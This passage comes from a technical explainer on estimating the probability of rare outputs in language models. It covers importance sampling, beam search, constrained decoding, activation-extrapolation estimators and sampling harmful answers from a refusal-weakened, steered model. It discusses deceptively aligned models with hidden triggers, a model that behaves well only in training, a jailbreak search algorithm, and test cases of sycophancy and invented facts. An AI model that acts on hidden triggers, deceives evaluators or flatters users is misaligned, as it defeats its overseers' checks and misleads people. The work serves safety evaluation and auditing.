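A small sample can hide this problem. With 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that none takes the decisive opening. All the weights then equal 0.0001, the computed standard error is zero, and the estimate is about a hundred times too low. Because no weight can exceed 1, the draws still give a valid upper bound. If all n draws have weights of at most c, then with 95% confidence the proposal produces larger weights less than about 3/n of the time, so P is below about c + 3/n. For the 100 misleading draws, this bound is 0.03,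 which is correct but no better than the rule of three gives for plain sampling. Establishing that an event is rarer than 3/n requires some reason to believe that the draws have not missed a decisive path.

### Beam search and the hybrid

Beam search can also estimate P without random sampling. It looks for the most probable members of the set and adds up their probabilities. It keeps a limited number of partial texts, called beams. At each step it extends every beam by every allowed token and keeps only the most probable results. The model gives the exact probability of each finished text, so the sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on P. The bound has no random error, but it can be far too low if many texts each contribute a little.

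Boyd and colleagues tried to control the shortfall by keeping enough beams at each step to cover a chosen share of the proposal's probability. They proved that if the finished beams cover a share C, the lower bound falls short of P by at most 1 − C. This guarantee limits absolute error, so it helps little with rare events. If P is 0.0001, guaranteeing a relative error of at most 10% requires coverage of 99.999%. The number of beams also grew exponentially with the length of the text, and they left this version out of their main comparisons.

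Their hybrid method searches first and then samples only what the search left out. It stores the tree of partial texts built during the search, removes the finished beams from it, and renormalises the probabilities along the branches. New samples then always fall outside the set of finished beams. If the beams have total probability p(B) under the model and q(B) under the proposal, the estimate is

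P̂ = p(B) + (1 − q(B)) · (average weight of the new samples).

The search supplies part of the estimate with no random error, and the sampling removes the bias. For a fixed number of samples, the hybrid always has a lower variance than importance sampling alone, unless that variance was already zero or the beams cover nothing. Boyd and colleagues are more cautious and say the variance may not be lower. The hybrid's variance is (1 − q(B))² times the variance among texts outside the beams, while those texts contribute at least 1 − q(B) times that same variance to the original total. The hybrid's variance is therefore at most 1 − q(B) times the original, so if the beams cover 40% of the proposal's probability, the variance falls by at least 40%. It is less certain that the hybrid does better for a fixed number of model runs, because runs spent on searching are no longer available for sampling.

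### What the experiments found

Boyd and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on four kinds of sequence: the product categories of successive Amazon reviews (29 categories), the apps people opened on their phones (88 apps), students' actions in online courses (98 actions) and the characters in Shakespeare's works (67 characters). They also used a pretrained GPT-2 with 350 million parameters on Wikipedia text.

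The experiments used 1,000 held-out sequences for each of the four smaller models. Given the first five items of a sequence, the task was to estimate the model's probability that the item that actually came K steps later would first appear at that step, with K from 3 to 11. In each comparison, every method had the same number of model runs, equal to the number the hybrid used with 10, 100 or 1,000 samples. The score was the median relative error.

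The hybrid had the lowest error on all four datasets and at every horizon. Beam search got worse quickly as K grew on every dataset except phone apps, where the model's predictions are unusually concentrated. A tenfold larger budget cut the error of importance sampling and of the hybrid to about a third, as expected when error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

For K up to 4, the researchers could compute the true answers on these datasets. For larger K, they used as the reference value an estimate from the same proposal with 10,000 to 100,000 samples, and stopped sampling once the computed variance fell below a tolerance. If those samples missed a path that contributes much of the answer, both the estimate being tested and the reference value would omit it, and the reported error would be too small. Since no weight exceeds 1, the missing amount is probably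 below 0.0003, so this is a serious concern only for queries with very small answers.

The comparison with plain sampling is harder to interpret. Boyd and colleagues report that plain sampling consistently gave estimates of zero, even at budgets large enough for 10,000 samples. That would imply probabilities below about 0.0003, but they also describe many of the true values as around 0.1 or smaller. An event with a probability of 0.1 would occur about a thousand times in 10,000 samples.

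The researchers traced much of the difference between search and sampling to entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Search works well when a few texts hold most of the probability, and fails when there are too many texts to list. To test this, they raised the phone-app model's temperature, which spreads its probability more evenly. Beam search's error rose towards 100%, while importance sampling's fell towards zero. The drop in importance sampling's error is expected from how the weights are calculated. If all tokens are equally likely, the allowed mass at each position depends only on how many tokens are allowed, so every text has the same weight and one sample gives the exact answer.

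A separate test compared the variance of importance sampling with that of plain sampling when estimating the probability that a given token appears at position K. Importance sampling had lower variance on every dataset, often by a wide margin, but its advantage shrank towards nothing as K rose from 4 to 15. This is probably because sampled texts have little time to diverge when K is small, so the model gives the token a similar probability after each of them. As K grows, the texts differ more, and so do the importance weights.

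A shrinking advantage doesn't mean a growing error, because the variance of plain sampling depends only on P and the number of samples. The researchers also ran the method at horizons of up to 100 steps, using 100 histories per dataset. With 10,000 samples, the median relative errors were:

| Dataset | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
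| Phone apps | 15.2% | 20.5% | 24.0% | 15.6% |
| Shakespeare | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Online courses | 11.9% | 15.2% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

On every dataset except Shakespeare, the error rose and then fell, though only slightly for Amazon reviews. Boyd and colleagues conjecture that the starting history matters less after many steps, so the model's predictions settle into a general pattern. Phone apps were the hardest dataset for sampling, although they had been the easiest for beam search. People tend to reopen the app they have just used, so the probability of seeing a rarely used app at step K may come mostly from the few sampled paths that opened it earlier, which would make this an example of the decisive-opening problem in real data.

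GPT-2's vocabulary is more than 500 times the size of the other models' vocabularies, so the researchers used only 100 histories and short horizons, and did not run the hybrid. The table gives median relative errors at the largest budget, measured against surrogate values. The last column is for uniform draws from the target set.

| K | Importance sampling | Beam search | Uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|
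| 3 | 11.4% | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 82.4% | 99.95% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 93.6% | 99.99% |

At K = 4, beam search's error was about six times that of importance sampling, which Boyd and colleagues report as a "6x reduction". They use the same figure for a second result, in which they estimated how soon GPT-2 would end a sentence that began with words such as "In my opinion". There, importance sampling had one-sixth of the variance of plain sampling for the same amount of computation. Its typical error was therefore about 2.4 times smaller, because error scales with the square root of variance. Only this second result measures the gain over plain sampling, and it comes from just four sentence openings.

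### From forecasting to constrained decoding

In his 2024 thesis, Boyd extended the method to events that can happen at any moment, such as purchases or page views. A model of such data gives each type of event a rate, and the proposal sets the rates of forbidden events to zero. The weight is e^(−R), where R is the total rate of the forbidden events added up over the period, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Boyd proves that the estimate has a lower variance than counting when P is strictly between 0 and 1 and the rates are finite.

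He tested this on records of film reviews, online courses and shopping, with 1,000 queries for each. For queries about when a given type of event first occurs, the variance fell by a factor of around a thousand on average. For queries about the type of the n-th event, whenever it happens, the median gain was only between 1.9 and 2.7. The method is guaranteed to give an improvement for both kinds of query, but not one of any particular size.

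Software developers use nearly the same proposal to make a model's output follow a strict format, such as JSON (a common format for exchanging data) or SQL (a language for querying databases). This technique, called locally constrained decoding, masks every token that would break the format and renormalises the rest. The allowed tokens now depend on the text so far, since a closing bracket is valid only after an opening one, but the weight is still the product of the allowed masses. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that commercial systems, including OpenAI's programming interface, widely use the technique.

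Developers usually keep the outputs and ignore the weights, so valid texts appear in the wrong proportions. *AdapTrack* (2025) shows that masking multiplies the relative probability of two valid texts by exactly the inverse ratio of their products of allowed masses. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives the same factor and notes that this distortion can steer the output towards openings that are easy to continue within the format but lead to wrong answers.

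*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model that gives 17 valid strings equal probability, so that each should appear 1/17 of the time. One such model writes five random binary digits, and the format allows 00000 and any string beginning with 1. The mask allows either first digit, so masked sampling starts with 0 half the time and then has to complete the string as 00000. That string appears in 1/2 of the outputs instead of 1/17. Its weight is 1/16, because the mask forces four digits that each had a probability of one half, while the other 16 strings have weight 1. The average weight is 17/32, which is the probability that five random digits fit the format.

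To get better answers, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) restored the importance weights, which determine how much each sampled answer counts, in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. They built on a framework for steering language models from *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023). With ten samples per problem, reweighting raised accuracy at writing database queries from 55.9% to 59.7%, and the average drug-likeness score of generated molecules from 0.189 to 0.228. It made no significant difference on a planning task. Loula and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

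A mask that depends on the text so far can handle far more sets than a fixed list for each position, but it can also make the lack of lookahead worse. In the earlier example, the target set contains the texts in which a token appears exactly three times in ten positions. If the model always gives that token a probability of 0.01, the true answer is about 0.00011. A single mask has to permit other tokens for as long as three appearances are still possible, so about 93% of draws reach the eighth position without the token, and the mask then forces it into the last three places. Those texts have a weight of one in a million, and the gain over plain sampling is only a factor of about 1.5. Splitting the target set into 120 product sets, as Boyd and colleagues do, works far better. Every text within a product set has the same weight, so one draw per set gives the exact answer.

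Sampling can also reach a point where no valid ending is possible. Dang and colleagues point out that a model writing JSON can keep opening brackets until it runs out of space, without breaking a rule. Their first improvement masks any token that would leave too little room for a valid ending.

The full remedy is to multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that a text continuing from it will end up in the target set. Loula and colleagues note that this would make the sampling exact, but that the chance is generally intractable to compute. Dang and colleagues approximate it with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model trained to imitate the language model, for which a short calculation can sum over all continuations, as with a Markov chain. With this approximation guiding the sampling, they needed significantly fewer samples to get close to the correct distribution on function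 calls, keyword-based writing and database queries. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo instead learns to estimate this chance through training.

### Events that no list of tokens defines

All of these methods need a rule that identifies forbidden tokens while the text is unfinished. Boyd acknowledges in his thesis that the most useful questions about text, such as when the mood or topic will change, often have no such rule. He suggests that these questions need softer constraints.

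The same difficulty arises when the target set is harmful text. Instructions for forging a passport and a warning about forged passports can use many of the same words, and a text that starts harmlessly can become harmful in its last paragraph. Almost no opening rules out a harmful ending, so the method can mask almost no tokens. If every token stays allowed, the allowed mass is 1 at every step, the proposal is the target model itself, and the method reduces to plain Monte Carlo.

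One could forbid the usual openings of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". If the model starts that way 99.9% of the time, each remaining answer has a weight of 0.001, and sampling could be much more efficient if many of those answers are harmful. But the estimate would leave out every answer that apologises and then complies, so it would give only a lower bound on the rate of harmful answers.

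## 2024: searching for the rare inputs that produce a given output

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that studies AI safety, worked on events that masking can't handle. Their prompts are random, as noted earlier, and the only way to tell whether a prompt belongs to the target set is to run the model on it. The wanted number is

P = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D,

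where D is a distribution over prompts, M(x) is the model's top token after prompt x, and t is the target token. The target set is therefore a set of prompts. The importance weights come from the probabilities of prompts under D, and the language model only decides which prompts are hits.

### Why such small probabilities matter

Training improves a model's average behaviour but has little effect on events too rare to occur during training. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes three situations in which these events matter. A model may process far more prompts in use than in training. The kinds of prompt may change after training, which can make a rare event common. Or the model may be deceptively aligned, behaving well only when it predicts that it is in training.

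In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles to 2032, but a capable model might spot other details that don't fit. They could instead randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that some rare combination would look convincing. Even if none of the articles they sampled triggered the behaviour, a method that estimated a small positive probability of it would reveal the problem, and developers could then train the model to lower that probability.

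### Two proposals built from gradients

Both of Wu and Hilton's proposal distributions favor prompts x that give the target token t a higher logit, M_t(x), which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A prompt is a hit when the target token has the highest logit, so raising M_t(x) usually brings a prompt closer to a hit, although another token's logit may rise too.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) applies when D chooses the token at each position independently. It keeps the positions independent and changes the probabilities at each one:

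g_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T).

Here p_i(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, and s_i(v) is a score for how much v contributes to the target logit at that position. The score comes from the gradient, which approximates how much the logit would change if v replaced the current token. ITGIS averages this gradient over prompts sampled from the proposal, so it has to update the scores and the proposal together. T controls how strongly the scores change the probabilities.

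Suppose a position has 1,000 equally likely tokens, one with a score of 5T and the others with scores of zero. The proposal raises the favoured token's probability from 0.1% to 12.9%, since e⁵ is about 148. If a prompt must have the favoured token in each of three such positions to produce the target output, P is one in a billion, but about one in 460 prompts drawn from the proposal is a hit. Sampling 65,536 prompts gives about 142 hits of equal weight and a relative error of about 8%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 100 billion prompts for similar precision.

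ITGIS can fail when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose the target logit is high only if the last two tokens are the same. Each token helps only if its neighbour matches, so if all tokens are equally likely, they all get the same average score. The proposal is then identical to D, so the method reduces to plain Monte Carlo.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt instead:

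g(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z.

Among all distributions over prompts, this one maximises the average target logit minus T times the KL divergence from D. No other distribution with the same average logit is as close to D by that measure. The importance weight is Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) over prompts from D. There are far too many prompts to compute this average exactly, so Z also has to be estimated from samples.

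There is no direct way to sample from g, so MHIS takes a random walk through the space of prompts:

1. Pick a position in the current prompt x at random.
2. Use the gradient of the target logit to give every possible replacement token a probability.
3. Draw a replacement, which gives a candidate prompt x′.
4. Move to x′ with probability min(1, [g(x′)φ(x | x′)] / [g(x)φ(x′ | x)]), where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ from x. Otherwise stay at x.

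Z cancels in the last step, so there is no need to compute it. In the long run, the walk visits each prompt x with frequency proportional to g(x). Wu and Hilton adapted their method for proposing token replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks. Successive prompts differ by at most one token, so a short walk may explore only one family of triggering prompts and miss the rest of the target set.

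Choosing T involves a trade-off in both methods. A high T keeps the proposal close to D, so it rarely produces a hit. A low T can concentrate the proposal on a few prompts and leave others with enormous weights.

### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton compared these proposals with methods that don't need to find a triggering prompt. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to its activations (the numbers inside the network), and calculates how often activations from that distribution would produce the target token.

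Their main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the last layer of activations, from which the model computes its logits. It first whitens them, which means changing coordinates so that all the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each activation vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. The chosen direction is that of the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target token. With n prompts, QLD pairs every a with every b and reports the fraction of pairs that give the target token:

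P̂ = (number of pairs i, j for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ gives t) / n².

From 65,536 prompts, this makes about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. Sorting the values of a avoids checking each pair, so the running time is nearly proportional to n. Suppose a hit needs an unusual a and an unusual b, which occur independently with probability one in 10,000 each. The sample would contain about six or seven of each but almost certainly no prompt with both. Pairing them gives about 43 hits among the 4.3 billion combinations, a fraction of about 10⁻⁸, which is the correct probability.

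This works only if a and b are independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Unusual values of one could still tend to occur with ordinary values of the other. QLD would then overestimate P, and using more prompts wouldn't correct the error. Wu and Hilton found that QLD's performance levelled off as the number of samples grew.

A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target logit falls below the highest logit on each prompt. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and uses it to estimate how often the gap would shrink to zero.

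### The 2024 comparison

The experiments tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of prompts. One distribution consisted of random hexadecimal characters, another of random Python tokens ending in a colon, and a third of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton randomly chose 256 target tokens from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or used all of them if there were fewer than 256. The reference probabilities came from the runs on 2³² prompts described earlier.

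Each method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many samples, plain Monte Carlo would average 0.66 hits for the most common targets and 0.00007 for the rarest.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss:

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold error in the same direction gives the same loss whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. Underestimates are penalised more heavily, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, which is a problem because several methods often returned zero.

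The researchers therefore replaced every estimate P̂ with a·P̂ᶜ + b before scoring it. They fitted a, b and c to the true probabilities of the other target tokens, separately for each method and distribution. With this adjustment, a method that always returned zero would score as well as the best constant guess. They used that constant guess to represent plain Monte Carlo.

After this correction, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference, which was barely better than a constant. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being harder to approximate with a linear function and responding more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent. Results also varied considerably between distributions.

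These rankings don't show how well the best possible sampler would do. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that more advanced methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten both proposals. The task was also deliberately simple. Each prompt token was independent of the others, and a developer worried about a single output token could just block it.

### Does an estimate have to find an example?

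Importance sampling performed best, but Wu and Hilton expected it to fail in the cases that worried them most. Its estimate is a sum of weights over the sampled prompts that trigger the behaviour, so it stays at zero until the sampler finds one. Getting a positive estimate is therefore at least as hard as finding such a prompt.

Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is computationally infeasible. But the outputs look random, so one can estimate the probability of any particular string as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without finding such an input.

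Wu and Hilton extend the argument to training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate changes its behaviour on the triggering prompts that the sampler found, which adversarial training already does. If the sampler finds no such prompts, there is nothing to train on. Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation "non-constructive" because its estimate can be positive without a known trigger, so developers could in principle train the model to lower that estimate.

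The comparison with adversarial training is right about which prompts can contribute, but an estimator, as Hilton notes, has to cover the triggers broadly or it will fail as in the two-part example, whereas an attacker needs only one trigger. The weights also measure how much of D each example represents, which an ordinary adversarial search doesn't do.

The SHA-256 example assumes that the output string is unrelated to the likely inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves when its input's hash equals a stored string, and that string is the hash of "hello". If one prompt in a million is "hello", the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶. Treating the hash as random still gives 10⁻⁷⁷, which is too low by a factor of about 10⁷¹. Plain Monte Carlo would do much better here, since ten million samples would probably contain about ten triggers.

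Someone who knew how the string was chosen could correct the estimate, but that information may not be available. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a family of functions in which half never trigger and half trigger on exactly one of N inputs, with no efficient way to tell which is which. A reasonable estimate of the trigger probability for any of them is 1/(2N), which is the correct average across the family. The true probability for each function is either 0 or 1/N, so an auditor can't use the estimate to determine whether a particular model has a trigger.

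The Alignment Research Center hopes to do better by using the information that shaped the model during training. It also argues that rough estimates may be enough, because a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe would cause one much more often than a model that could do so only by accident. Hilton accepts that an estimator may need someone to point out a hidden backdoor. So the argument identifies cases where importance sampling must fail, but it doesn't show that another method would reliably succeed in them.

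There is now evidence that estimation without sampling can work in simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method tracks the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the activations from layer to layer. They used it to estimate the probability that an output exceeds a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples take. The relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times smaller than 1/5,695.

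Wu and colleagues also used such estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, and training gives a network structure that the method doesn't account for. Hilton said in 2025 that no such method had yet outperformed sampling in realistic transformers.

The difficulty of finding an example also depends on whether the prompt or the answer is random. Wu and Hilton treat the prompt as random, so they have to search for one that produces the given output. When the prompt is fixed and the answers are random, a less safe version of the model can often write the examples itself.

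### Scoring raw estimates

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitted correction in the 2024 comparison. Fitting a, b and c requires the true probabilities of other rare outputs, which an auditor wouldn't have. The correction can also hide serious faults, because it turns an estimate of zero into a positive number and removes any constant factor by which a method overestimates or underestimates.

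To score raw estimates, they introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, it is

P^(α−2) · ∫ (u − P)(u + ε)^(−α) du, integrated from P to P̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when P̂ is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The loss penalizes both about equally at α = 1.5, and penalizes underestimates more when α is higher. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. An optional factor gives extra weight to the rarest events.

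Several errors show how much the choice of α matters. These values come from the formula with ε set to zero, except in the last row, which uses Parulekar and Liu's settings.

| Error | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| Estimate of zero when P = 10⁻⁷ | 334 | about 303,000 |

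Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It searches among activations instead of prompts, and reaches the rare event through a series of easier steps. The score of an activation is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so a score of zero or more means a hit. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution to the whitened activations from 65,536 ordinary prompts, and start with 2,000 of these activations.
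2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the current activations pass. Discard the others and replace them with copies of those that passed.
3. Move each activation at random for 900 steps. The moves follow the fitted distribution, and the method rejects any that would take the score below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that passed at each stage.

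Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 stages, since 0.4¹⁸ is roughly 10⁻⁷. The random moves make the copies differ, so each stage covers more of the region above the threshold.

If the moves explore each region properly, the estimate is accurate for the fitted distribution. This distribution may not match the model's real activations, and some of the activations found may not correspond to any prompt. Like QLD, the method assumes independence, in this case between the whitened coordinates of the fitted distribution. To allow for extreme values, it uses a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In a test with 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal prompts, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the Student-t distribution.

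Parulekar and Liu fixed an error in the QLD code that had made QLD's results worse, then reran the 2024 benchmark without the fitted correction. The table shows losses averaged over the eight prompt distributions.

| Loss and model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5, 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5, 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
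| α = 2, 1 layer | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| α = 2, 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2, 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The two importance-sampling methods, which had performed best in 2024, now came last. They often found no triggering prompt, and the new loss penalises the resulting zeros instead of allowing them to be corrected. The penalty depends heavily on ε, so the choice of ε partly explains the gap of several orders of magnitude at α = 2. MHIS still did better than ITGIS on the four-layer model and worse on the one-layer model, as in the original study.

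The order of the other two methods depends on how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. GA-AMLS has the lower loss at α = 1.5, though only narrowly in the two-layer model, where the hexadecimal prompts account for two-thirds of its loss. QLD has the lower loss at α = 2 because it tends to overestimate, which the loss penalises only lightly at that setting. On seven of the eight distributions in the one-layer model, QLD's loss at α = 2 is between 3.8 and 6.2, compared with 5.0 for a method that made every estimate 400 times too high.

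Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing the method to suit the purpose. Someone auditing for catastrophic risks might accept QLD's false alarms, while a user who wants to avoid them might prefer GA-AMLS. But a fixed guess is a useful baseline for both. Since every true probability in the benchmark lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, always guessing 10⁻⁷ is never wrong by more than a factor of 100. Its loss at α = 1.5 is at most 16.2, lower than every average in the top half of the table. At α = 2, always guessing 10⁻⁵ has a loss of at most 8.2, about the same as QLD's average with one layer and far less than any average with two or four.

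A fixed guess gives every token the same probability, and choosing it requires knowing the range of the answers in advance. After Wu and Hilton's correction, QLD's estimates beat the best fixed guess, so they contain information about which outputs are rarer. Without that correction, neither QLD nor GA-AMLS gives probabilities accurate enough to trust. For GA-AMLS, the standard deviation of the error across tokens was between 0.7 and 3.1 powers of ten.

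The comparison also didn't give each method the same amount of compute. GA-AMLS took three to seven times as long per target as the importance-sampling methods and 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. On the two-layer model, it used around 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS. With more compute, MHIS and ITGIS might have found some of the prompts they missed.

GA-AMLS had its clearest advantage over QLD on rare outputs. When Parulekar and Liu removed the rarest targets, whose reference probabilities are noisy, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. For outputs with at least 2,000 reference hits (a probability above about 5 × 10⁻⁷), QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models.

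## 2026: sampling from a less safe version of the model

A safety-trained chatbot refuses most harmful requests but usually keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. Researchers who have the model's weights can weaken its tendency to refuse, so that it often writes harmful answers. Angell and colleagues use such a weakened version as the proposal. For one fixed prompt, they draw answers from it, have a judge mark each as harmful or harmless, and compute the ordinary weighted estimate of P, the probability that the target model answers that prompt harmfully.

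Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. At that probability, 500 answers sampled directly from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

### Steering, switching and mixing

Activation steering produces the weakened version without any training. It shifts the model's internal activations, while the model writes, along a direction associated with a behaviour such as refusing or flattering the user. The steering strength is the size of this shift. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, which raises the hit rate. It also makes their wording less like the target model's, so the weights vary more.

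Two further settings bring the proposal back towards the target model. The first is a switch point, s. The steered model writes the first s tokens, and the target model writes the rest. From token s + 1 onwards both distributions are the same, so each ratio is exactly 1 and the weight stops changing. If the earlier calculation for long texts is repeated with a standard deviation of 0.3 per token, steering all of a 300-token answer leaves an effective fraction of about two in a trillion, while switching after 20 tokens leaves 17%.

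The drawback is that the target model may return to refusing after the switch. This matters less if the opening largely decides the outcome. Suppose the target model starts to comply with probability 0.0002, finishes half of those answers harmfully, and never gives a harmful answer after any other opening. Then P is 0.0001. If the steered model always starts to comply, and its openings occur in the same proportions as the target model's compliant openings, every sample has a weight of 0.0002 and half of the samples are harmful. Estimating P with a relative error of 10% then takes 100 samples. But if the target model is equally unlikely to turn harmful after every opening, steering the opening doesn't help.

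The other setting, α, mixes the two models' next-token probabilities at every step:

g_mix(v) = α · p(v) + (1 − α) · g(v).

The defensive mixtures described earlier sample each whole answer from one randomly picked model, which caps every weight at 1/α. Token-level mixing in effect picks a model again for each token. The target model is picked for all T tokens with probability α^T, so the weight can reach α^(−T). For α = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the cap is 10 for a whole-answer mixture and 10¹⁰⁰ for a token-level one.

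Weights near the second cap are unlikely, because the steered model would have to give every token in the answer almost no probability, but a cap of 10¹⁰⁰ offers no practical protection. Combining the two settings, with a switch after s tokens, gives a more useful cap of α^(−s), which is 1,024 for α = 0.5 and s = 10.

Angell and colleagues state that mixing and switching both reduce the variance of the estimate. That can be true only up to a point, because setting α to 1, or switching before the first token, makes the proposal identical to the target model, and the method is then plain Monte Carlo.

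### Choosing the settings with the cross-entropy method

Let φ stand for a choice of steering strength, switch point and α, and let g_φ be the resulting proposal. Angell and colleagues look for the φ that brings g_φ closest to the ideal proposal p* in KL divergence:

D(φ) = Σ p*(x) · log p*(x) − Σ p*(x) · log g_φ(x).

The first sum doesn't depend on φ, so minimising D means maximising the second. Since p*(x) is p(x)/P inside the target set Q and zero outside, the quantity to minimise is

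−(1/P) · Σ p(x) · log g_φ(x), summed over x in Q.

The unknown factor 1/P is the same for every φ and can be dropped. What remains is a sum over harmful answers, which importance sampling can estimate using any distribution r that produces some:

L(φ) = −(1/k) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ)] · 1_Q(xᵢ) · log g_φ(xᵢ), with x₁, …, x_k drawn from r.

This is the cross-entropy method, a standard tool in rare-event simulation. For r, Angell and colleagues pick random settings for each answer, so the batch contains answers from many versions of the model. They can then compare all the candidates using one batch, because a new φ changes only log g_φ(xᵢ). Computing that term takes a scoring run on each existing answer but no new sampling.

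In the earlier example, 90% of harmful answers carry a warning and 10% are blunt. Suppose strong steering gives blunt answers with probability 0.89 and answers with a warning with probability 0.01, while mild steering gives them with probabilities 0.03 and 0.27. Within each kind, individual answers have the same relative probabilities as under the target model. Up to a shared constant, the objective is about 4.2 for strong steering and 1.5 for mild, so the search picks mild steering, even though it produces harmful answers only a third as often. This is the right choice because a 10% relative error takes about 230 samples with mild steering and 8,000 with strong.

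Suppose the search batch happens to contain only blunt answers. The objective becomes 0.1 for strong steering and 3.5 for mild, and the search picks the wrong one. The method can tune the proposal only to the kinds of harmful answer that appeared in the search batch.

Angell and colleagues run the search on a tenth of the prompts and use the winning settings for all of them. Dropping 1/P makes no difference for a single prompt, but in a sum over several prompts it weights each one by its P. Unless the sum corrects for this, a prompt with P = 0.1 has a thousand times the influence of one with P = 0.0001, and the settings will best suit the high-P prompts, which need importance sampling least.

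The settings also depend on the definition of harm. Liu and colleagues point out that proposal-based methods may fail when the definition of the event changes. For example, if a developer lowers the judge's threshold, the target set expands to include milder answers that the tuned proposal may rarely produce.

### Harmful requests, flattery and invented facts

The main experiment used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and the five models from the repeated-sampling test. For each model and request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the tuned proposal and compared the estimate with the harmful fraction of 10,000 plain samples. The benchmark's own judge, a small language model trained to grade how much an answer would help someone with bad intentions, graded the answers. Most estimates were close to the reference values. At equal sample sizes, importance sampling came closer to the reference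 values than plain sampling did. It also gave non-zero estimates for many more requests with 500 samples than plain sampling did with 1,000.

A second experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but leading prompts, 20 for each of two unwanted traits, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). One prompt asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied with a Latin name and a habitat. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. An answer counted only if both scores were at least 50, which excluded gibberish produced by heavy steering. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination.

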